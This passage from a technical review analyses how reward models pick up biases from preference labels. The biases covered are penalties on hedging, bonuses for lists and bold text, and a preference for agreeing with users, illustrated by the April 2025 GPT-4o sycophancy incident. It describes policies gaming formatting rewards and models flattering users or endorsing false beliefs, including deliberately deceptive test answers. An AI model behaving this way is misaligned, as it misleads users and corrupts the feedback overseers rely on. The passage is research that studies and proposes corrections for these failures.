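Better checking would help by raising the value of correctness. If labellers chose the right answer 95% of the time, correctness would be worth 2.94, and a hedged correct answer would outscore a plain wrong one by about 0.75. But the penalty on hedging would not change, so the reward model would still score a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Correcting that would take comparisons in which labellers knew both answers were wrong and preferred the hedged one.

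*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a test in which human judges could check answers against a reference. Hedging barely changed their accuracy, which was 87.0% with hedges and 87.3% without. It affected LLM judges more. The test used only 100 questions, so it could have missed an effect of a few points on the human judges. They were also judging whether answers were correct, not which they preferred, so they might still have chosen the unhedged version of a correct answer.

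Skywork AI's 2025 dataset suggests that fact-checking alone is not enough. Its annotators checked facts, but the three reward models trained on it have the largest hedging penalties in the table. This is only weak evidence against checking, because language models labelled most of the data. If those models had the same bias against hedges as the LLM judges in the 2024 test, their labels could have reintroduced it.

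The evidence that labels cause this bias is weaker than it was for length. Changing the data turned the length bonus into a penalty, whereas all five reward models penalise hedging, across several base models and training sets. The labels could cause that, but so could a tendency in the base models. Zhou and colleagues found slight evidence against the second explanation. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the versions without RLHF hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and RLHF reversed the pattern. But this finding concerns how the models write, and a reward model built on one of them might still score hedged answers lower.

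## Lists, bold text and other formatting

A policy can add lists, headings and bold text to an answer without improving its content, so it can easily exploit any reward for formatting. In the experiment with 25 reward models, a policy came to use lists in about half of its answers, although lists were equally common in preferred and rejected training examples. In larger datasets, lists are not equally common in the two groups.

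### Formatting in preferred and rejected answers

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counts formatting in four preference datasets. One holds about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and pick the better one. GPT-4 labelled two others, AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval compares many models' answers with those of one GPT-4 model, while for UltraFeedback GPT-4 rated four separate qualities of each answer. The fourth dataset, RLHFlow, combines 700,000 comparisons from many sources. Each cell of the table gives the figure for preferred answers, then the figure for rejected answers.

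| Dataset | Words | With a list | With bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 192 / 160 | 38.8% / 31.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% |
| AlpacaEval | 325 / 239 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 198 / 175 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 3.2% / 2.6% |
| RLHFlow | 167 / 140 | 15.0% / 10.8% | 2.4% / 1.7% |

From these shares, we can roughly estimate how often formatted answers win. If lists occurred independently in the two answers of each Arena pair, the answer with a list would win about 58% of the comparisons in which only one answer had a list. The same calculation gives about 63% for bold text. Answers to the same prompt probably tend to share a format, which would make these mixed pairs rarer and the true win rates higher. The win rates don't show that users voted for the formatting, because formatted answers are also longer and may come from better models.

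Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more biased toward formatting than people are. AlpacaEval is a poor test of this because one of the two responses in every comparison comes from the same GPT-4 model. If that model uses a lot of bold text and beats most rivals for other reasons, bold text will be common among the winning responses whether or not the judge favors it.

They also conclude that GPT-4 favors emojis and people do not. That claim comes from the paper's first version, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), which found emojis in 0.07% of the answers Arena users preferred and 0.62% of those they rejected. The 2025 version changes the first figure to 0.73%, which removes the evidence for the claim.

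### One answer, with and without the formatting

To isolate the effect of each feature, Zhang and colleagues took answers that had it and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs per feature. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and four open preference models on the pairs, all four built on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. FsfairX is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. ArmoRM scores several qualities separately and combines the scores, the pairwise model takes both answers as input together, and Skywork-Critic generates a written judgement. The table shows how often each model chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half. An affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here are".

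| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Pairwise model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |

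All five reward models favour bold text, so averaging their scores would not remove that preference. They differ on emojis. FsfairX was trained on the RLHFlow data, where emojis and exclamation marks are slightly more common in rejected answers, and it gives both lower scores. The pairwise model comes from the same project and was probably trained on much the same data, yet it favours both, so how often a feature appears in chosen and rejected answers doesn't fully determine what a model learns.

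These win rates don't measure the size of a bonus, because any positive bonus decides between otherwise identical answers. GPT-4, which could declare a tie, did so on 53% of the list pairs. Its wins, ties and losses imply a win rate of 71% on those pairs, a little below the 75.8% in the table. Removing the markers from a list can also leave awkward fragments, and a judge may be right to mark those down.

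Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of FsfairX that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce several biases, but not formatting bias. Its win rate for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### A few hundred pairs are enough

Zhang and colleagues tested whether labels can cause such a preference by controlling the formatting in a reward model's training data. They started from UltraFeedback and, according to the 2024 version, deleted every pair in which either answer contained any of the features, which left 71,600 pairs. They then mixed in a small number of new pairs, each made from a single answer, with the formatted version labelled as preferred and the stripped version as rejected. They added bold pairs and list pairs in separate runs, each time training a reward model from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the mixture and testing it on the 200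 pairs for each feature.

| Pairs added | Chooses bold, after adding bold pairs | Chooses lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The 0.7% dose is about 500 pairs, and even 100 pairs had a large effect on lists. The loss function helps to explain why so few were enough. The two answers in an added pair differ only in formatting, so if formatting earns a bonus $w$, the loss on that pair is

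$$-\log\sigma(w).$$

The loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, and nothing else in the pair can reduce it. The rest of the dataset contains no lists, so no other comparison pushes $w$ back down. The added pairs make up only 0.7% of the data but provide all of the evidence about lists. An ordinary dataset would also contain pairs in which the answer without a list won. If 10,000 existing pairs compared an answer with a list to one without, and each kind won half the time, adding 500 pairs that all favored lists would raise the win rate of lists only to 52.4%.

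The experiment proves that labels can create a format preference, but its labels were artificial. Another comparison in the same paper tells us more about real labels. When Zhang and colleagues left the formatted pairs in UltraFeedback and added nothing, the reward model chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. When they deleted the formatted pairs, which made up 57% of the total, those figures fell to 49% and 52.5%. The smaller dataset also reduced the model's accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points on four groups of benchmark questions, but that is far too little to explain the change in its preference for lists. This is strong evidence that the preference came from the data, even though GPT-4 had labelled the data by rating helpfulness, honesty and similar qualities.

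The 57.5% in the first row of the table is less certain. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a preference for bold that remained after every formatted example was removed. The preference could plausibly come from the base model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which uses bold text in over 40% of its answers. But with 200 test pairs, 57.5% is only about two standard errors above an even split, and the other deletion run gave 49%.

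### What optimisation does with the preference

Best-of-$n$ sampling carried the preference over into the output. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write up to 256 answers per prompt and used the reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs to choose among them. The share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest, because if the bonus for bold text had outweighed everything else, the reward model would have chosen an answer with bold text for nearly every prompt where one was available. The reward model trained without added pairs also increased both shares, so some of the formatting probably accompanied other features that the reward models scored highly.

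Repeated training had a much larger effect. The starting policy, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences, used bold text in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. The researchers trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the better answer in each pair without a separate reinforcement learning step. Each pair consisted of the policy's own answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. One round on 60,000 prompts raised bold text to 4.2% of answers and lists to 44.8%. Three rounds on 20,000 prompts each, with new answers for each round, raised them to 26.9% and 55.6%. Reinforcement learning with PPO raised them to 22.7% and 46.9%.

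The closed-form optimum suggests why rounds matter. After each round the penalty on drift was measured from the latest policy instead of the original one, so a score difference of $\Delta r$ can multiply the odds by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$ again and again. After three rounds the factor is

$$\exp(3\,\Delta r/\beta),$$

as if $\beta$ had been a third as large. In practice the growth was slower. One round multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, and three rounds by about 99, well short of the 1,600 or so that the formula predicts from the first figure.

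No three-round run used a reward model trained without the added pairs, so it is hard to say how much those pairs contributed. Ordinary preference data may have the same effect. In another project, a policy was trained from the same starting model by repeated DPO, with a reward model trained on more preference data. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

### When is a preference for lists an error?

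Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts. If they like lists, a reward model that gives lists a bonus is correctly predicting their preferences, and it's not obvious that the bonus should be removed. The bonus is harder to justify when it comes from paid labellers, who judge answers on behalf of other people and may not share their taste.

In Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4's formatting preferences range from reasonable to pointless. When two models were asked for five countries beginning with S, one wrote a numbered list and the other put the names on one line. GPT-4 preferred the list, as many readers would. When two models were asked to choose a category for a news headline, both answered "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the answer in bold.

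A third example is meant to show formatting overriding content. The question is how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, but ranked A above B once A had bold text. In terms of scores, with $f$ for the formatting bonus, this requires

$$f > r(B) - r(A) > 0.$$

The gap on the right may be tiny, though, since both answers give the correct 148.51 metres. Zhang and colleagues consider B more rigorous, partly because of its mathematical notation, but in their example the equations appear as raw typesetting code, which many people would find harder to read. A small bonus for legibility seems fair here, but it would be a mistake if it ranked a neatly formatted wrong answer above a plain correct one.

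Optimisation can also exaggerate a reasonable preference, as it did with length in the first section's worked example. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 58% preference for lists multiplies the odds of a list by about 25. If the reward model gives the same bonus on every prompt, the policy will use lists even where most readers would prefer a paragraph.

### How leaderboards adjust for style

Leaderboards based on votes face the same problem, because a developer can climb the ranking by making answers longer or more heavily formatted. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one strength $\theta$ for each language model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, added terms for four differences between the answers: length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. The chance that model $A$ beats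 model $B$ becomes

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\gamma_j z_j\Big).$$

Each $z_j$ is a normalised version of $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the lengths or counts for the two answers. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. The regression estimates the model strengths $\theta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma_j$ together. Ranking by $\theta$ alone compares the models as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

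Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit difference in length would raise a 50% win rate to 56%, while a one-unit difference in lists would raise it to 50.8%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Including length therefore removes nearly three quarters of the apparent preference for lists, which suggests that voters like lists themselves much less than the raw counts imply. Later experiments test this more directly by having people rate answers that differ only in structure.

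Small coefficients could still change the ranking, because many models were close together. The table shows the ranks of four models. A lower number is better, and ties are possible.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

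AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version that uses the same idea. It fits a logistic regression to GPT-4's choices and predicts each model's win rate for a length difference of zero. Length enters the regression as $\tanh(\Delta\ell/s)$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length and $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences. This function flattens out, so once one answer is much longer than the other, further length hardly changes the prediction. But this version doesn't adjust for formatting. Over the three rounds of DPO described above, the policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1% while bold text spread through its answers. We can't tell from the score how much the bold text helped.

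The Arena leaderboard now belongs to a company called Arena, formerly LMArena. In 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the regression to emojis and emotional tone. Very positive answers had won 64% of the time against neutral ones. The adjustment lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. LMArena said at the time that Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

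As of 2026, Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in chat. In May 2026 it extended the method to two other biases, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. It added one regression term for a tendency to choose the answer on the left, and another for an advantage of models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Other leaderboards make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), for example, describes controls for length, formatting and loading time.

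### Does style control remove helpful formatting?

One objection to style control is that it removes credit for formatting that makes an answer better. LMSYS acknowledges a similar problem with length. Its analysis is observational, so it can't separate a preference for length from the value of what longer answers contain, such as a worked explanation on a reasoning question.

The credit a model loses to the adjustment depends on how other models use formatting. Suppose lists add 0.4 to an answer's log-odds on half of all prompts and subtract 0.2 on the other half. If models use lists equally often on both halves, the regression coefficient will be roughly 0.1. A model that uses lists only where they help gains 0.2 on average and loses 0.05 to the adjustment, so it keeps most of the benefit. A model that uses lists everywhere gains 0.1 on average and loses all of it, which seems right. But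 if every model used lists only where they help, the coefficient would be 0.4, and the adjustment would remove the whole benefit. The objection is therefore strongest when models already format their answers well. Arena publishes both rankings, which at least lets readers decide whether they want the adjustment.

Zhang and colleagues built a similar adjustment into a reward model, which raises the same question. Their network produces two scores, $r_q$ for quality and $r_f$ for formatting, and learns to predict the labels from the sum. With $c$ for the number of bold passages or list items in an answer and $\rho$ for correlation, training also minimises

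$$|\rho(r_q, c)| - \rho(r_f, c).$$

This pushes the effect of formatting into $r_f$, so that developers can discard it and keep $r_q$. Bold text is so rare that many training batches contain none, which made the correlations unstable and the reward model less accurate. Grouping the pairs with formatted answers together and skipping the extra term for the rest largely solved this. With both features controlled, the model chose bold text 50.5% of the time, down from 89%, and lists 53% of the time, down from 92.5%. Its benchmark accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

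That benchmark result doesn't show whether the reward model could still recognise when a list makes an answer better. Before measuring accuracy, Zhang and colleagues removed every test pair in which one answer had bold text or a list and the other did not. Accuracy on the remaining pairs shows only that the model could still judge content.

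## Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. If labellers prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model can learn that preference just as it learns a preference for length. But agreement is harder to judge than length, because users are often right, and an answer should agree with them when they are.

### Agreement in the labels

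Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in human comparisons that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the human choices with a logistic regression:

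$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does, and 0 if they are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With all other features equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 56% win rate multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 11.

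Not all of this effect is sycophancy. The feature covers the user's preferences as well as beliefs, so suggesting a meatless recipe to a vegetarian would count as a match. GPT-4 also rated truthfulness, and where it missed an error, the regression could attribute an effect of accuracy to agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) rechecked three preference datasets, including this one, with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

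The bias also depends on what counts as agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

To test agreement with false claims, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty based on the probability the language model Claude 2 assigned to each being true. They then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to compare a persuasive paragraph that agreed with the misconception against two kinds of correction.

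The reward model scored the false paragraph above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. Length and detail could explain much of that result. The false paragraph usually scored below corrections that explained the mistake, but it still scored above them 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

A language model wrote the false paragraphs under instructions to deceive, and the researchers used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 drafts. The explained corrections were not selected this way, so the false paragraphs had an unusual advantage. The 45% therefore measures how well the reward model resists a highly optimised falsehood, and is little evidence of how often ordinary sycophantic answers win.

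Five crowdworkers also compared each false paragraph with an explained correction, without looking anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not written the prompts, so they had no personal stake in whether the response agreed with the user. Some of the labels that favour sycophancy may come from people who can't tell that the user is wrong, the same problem that led labellers to favour a confident tone.

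Claude 2's reward model often failed to select truthful answers when they were available. For each of the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers from a policy instructed to deceive and used the reward model to select the best one. It selected a truthful answer for only about 25% of the misconceptions, while a perfect judge would have found one for about 75%. The reward model did better when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, so it had some ability to recognise accuracy that it did not use by default.

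Optimisation reduced some kinds of sycophancy and increased others. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an ordinary policy and selected the best, the selected answer repeated users' errors less often as the sample grew. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

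Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 models at different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did. That training includes both imitation of example answers and preference optimisation, so this comparison alone doesn't show that preference labels are responsible.

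### From tilted labels to a sycophantic policy

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically when biased labels make a policy more sycophantic. They consider a prompt $x$ in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it ($A=1$) and those that correct it ($A=0$).

The first step is to find what a perfect learner would make of unlimited labels. As with the length bonus, if the labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ is the log-odds that labellers prefer $y_1$. Averaging over the answers the starting policy would write gives the mean reward gap:

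$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y_1)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y_0)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

A positive gap means the reward is higher, on average, for answers that agree with the user than for corrections. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, cannot create such a gap.

Labellers can choose agreement more often than not and still produce a negative gap. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are

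$$0.9 \times 0.405 + 0.1 \times (-4.595) \approx -0.09.$$

Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap stays positive if the average log-odds exceed $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the fitted win rates and all win rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the average log-odds are 0.405, the gap stays positive for any average error below about 3.6 percentage points.

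The second step is training. The closed-form optimum multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a constant. Let $m_1$ be the average of this factor over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the corrections. If the starting policy agrees with probability $p$, the odds of agreement after training are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

so sycophancy on this prompt rises exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. When the penalty on drift is strong, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the condition reduces to $\Delta(x) > 0$.

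With a weaker penalty, a few extreme scores can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. Agreement scores much higher on average. A policy that starts with an even split agrees about 70% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it almost always gives one of the rare corrections that score 3. A few very high-scoring sycophantic answers can likewise dominate the policy's output even when corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar condition for best-of-$n$, which depends on which answers are among the highest-scoring.

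They also point out that training changes little if the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief. That depends on the strength of optimisation. With a uniform agreement bonus of 0.405 and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing about 37% of the time.

### Why the result applies to every ensemble member

Shapira and colleagues do not discuss ensembles, but their first step applies directly to ensembles. It assumes unlimited labels and a learner that can represent any reward, so a small sample or a limited network cannot be the cause of the gap. Every reward model that learns the labels perfectly learns the same gap, whatever its seed or base model. With limited data, the ensemble members' gaps vary, but averaging them only brings the result closer to the gap in the labels, as it did with the length bonus.

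### The smallest correction that prevents an increase

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that stops training from raising the rate of agreement with false beliefs. Among all policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The answer is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing answer, with

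$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

When $m_1 > m_0$, the penalty multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by $m_0/m_1$, which returns the odds of agreement to their starting value. The relative odds among agreeing answers, and among corrections, are the same as after ordinary training. If agreement earns a uniform bonus of 0.405, the penalty is also 0.405. If ordinary training would reduce sycophancy, the penalty is zero.

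This correction prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what the starting policy already has. If that policy endorses a false belief 40% of the time, the corrected policy may do so as well. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising.

Either version of the penalty requires detecting both when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. Penalising all agreement would teach the policy to contradict users who are right. Agreement can also be implicit, for instance when an answer mentions only evidence on the user's side, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers didn't test their penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the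 reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-$n$ sampling.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added wrong guesses or objections from the user. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

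The three reward models had similar rates, but this doesn't show that they favoured agreement on the same prompts, which would matter for an ensemble. The researchers acknowledge that the two instructions may also have changed the length and tone of the answers. Some prompts are also odd tests of accuracy. One asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, where agreeing does little harm.

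They next split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-$n$ with a different policy. As $n$ grew, the policy agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. The average scores of one policy's answers therefore predicted how selection would change another policy's answers. This supports the step from reward to behaviour, but it doesn't test the step from labels to reward, because the researchers did not measure the labellers' preferences on these prompts.

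Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the bias toward agreement. Labellers may like supportive answers even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief. The second cause should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Companies collect such ratings through thumbs-up buttons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

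OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

A simple calculation shows how adding a signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores agreement 0.2 below correction, while the thumbs-up reward scores it 0.6 above. If the new signal has weight $w$ and the old one $1-w$, the combined gap is

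$$-0.2(1-w) + 0.6w = 0.8w - 0.2,$$

which becomes positive once $w$ exceeds 0.25. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real weights. They illustrate that combining different rewards can introduce a bias as well as dilute one.

Before release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the other results. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users like agreement, such a trial will favour sycophancy, just as the training signal does. Similarly, an evaluator trained on biased comparisons will fail to detect a bias it shares with a reward model.

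OpenAI's two accounts explain the sycophancy differently. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week of the withdrawal, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second account, published on May 2, lists changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Its "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial alone but that they may have contributed in combination. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

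The accounts show that the update was more sycophantic and that the company's checks failed to stop it, but not that the thumbs-up signal caused the increase. To show that, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the update that each left out one change and compare their behaviour, and neither account reports such an experiment. The incident fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues, but the thumbs-up explanation is still only a plausible hypothesis.

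OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early, and revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. The sycophancy tests address the failure most directly, because they can measure sycophancy without relying on whether users liked the answer.

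### An AI labeller with instructions against sycophancy

Labels from an AI model that follows written principles can still favour agreement with the user, as human labels do. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three language models each rank answers according to the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, a long document that explicitly discourages sycophancy.

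To see what the rankings rewarded, the researchers turned the constitution into a list of 329 behaviours and used the 89 that varied enough to be informative or that they planned to adjust. The same language model scored every answer on each behaviour. A linear reward then predicted the rankings:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x,y),$$

where $\phi_j$ is the score for behaviour $j$ and $w_j$ its fitted weight. For sycophancy, the score reflects how far the model's judgement moves towards the user's wishes compared with its reply to a neutral version of the prompt.

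Sycophancy had a positive weight in the reward fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings, despite the constitution. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B, so the problem depended on the labeller, and written principles alone did not prevent it. One weight among 89 is uncertain evidence of why Gemma favoured sycophantic answers, because they may share other qualities that it preferred. A policy trained on the reward would have the same incentive to be sycophantic either way.

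Because sycophancy has its own weight, developers can adjust that weight without collecting new labels. Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for shifting towards the user's opinion and an equal one for shifting away from it, so that the policy couldn't avoid the penalty by becoming contrary. They used the adjusted reward to choose training answers, then measured how much a model's rating of a text changed when the user claimed to like or dislike it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced this change for all three models. The training texts were poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to arguments. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the sycophancy scores contained errors.

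A more general fix is to constrain the signs of the weights during fitting, so that undesirable behaviours can't have positive weights and desirable ones can't have negative weights. The rankings still determine how much each behaviour matters. Gaebler and colleagues repeated their experiments with this constraint and got similar results. However, a weight that would wrongly have been positive can end up at zero, which removes the reward for sycophancy without penalising it. Other behaviours that accompany sycophancy, such as overly soft criticism, also need the right signs, or they may restore some of the incentive.

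Leaving information out of the reward can also protect against a bias. In a separate experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. They then trained five ordinary reward models of different sizes and families on the altered labels. These models largely reproduced the bias and passed it on to policies, which also gave more stereotyped film recommendations. The linear reward barely changed, because its list recorded whether gender affected an answer but not which gender benefited.

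## Tracing an error to its source

A reward model may favour a feature because the labels did, because its base model did, or because of chance in one training run, and the scores alone don't show which. Researchers first need to establish that the model responds to the feature itself and not to something that tends to accompany it. They then have to change one possible source at a time and see whether the preference changes.

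### Rewriting an answer twice

One can measure a feature's effect on the score by having a language model rewrite an answer to change only that feature, then comparing the scores of the two versions, but rewriters change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only the feature. If the original has typos and the rewrite doesn't, the comparison mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of better spelling.

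Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the feature, and to compare the two rewritten versions with each other. Let $w$ be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q$ stand for everything else that rewriting may disturb. Suppose the reward is a sum, $g(w) + h(q)$. For an original answer that has the feature, one rewrite gives

$$r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{first}} = g(1) - g(0) + h(q_0) - h(q_1),$$

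while two rewrites give

$$r_{\text{second}} - r_{\text{first}} = g(1) - g(0) + h(q_2) - h(q_1).$$

The last two terms of the second line cancel on average if rewriting disturbs $q$ in the same way in both directions.

To check this against a known answer, Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter itself should not affect a reward model's score. One of the reviews with added typos scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2 points for the initial vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

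On several public reward models, simply comparing long answers with short ones gave much larger length effects than double rewriting did. Some of the apparent bias towards length therefore comes from other qualities of long answers.

The errors don't cancel if they depend on the direction of the rewrite. Making an answer longer may add facts and making it shorter may drop them, so the two versions may differ in content as well as length.

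### Asking people again

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to study five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they took 100 questions and made two answers to each, one with more of the feature than the other. Four public reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, scored the pairs. All four were trained on the same Skywork dataset.

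The researchers then collected new human votes on the same pairs. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the researchers voted themselves because the questions were about language-processing research and required expertise.

They report two measures. Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the answer with more of the feature minus the score of the other, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the answer with more of it and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

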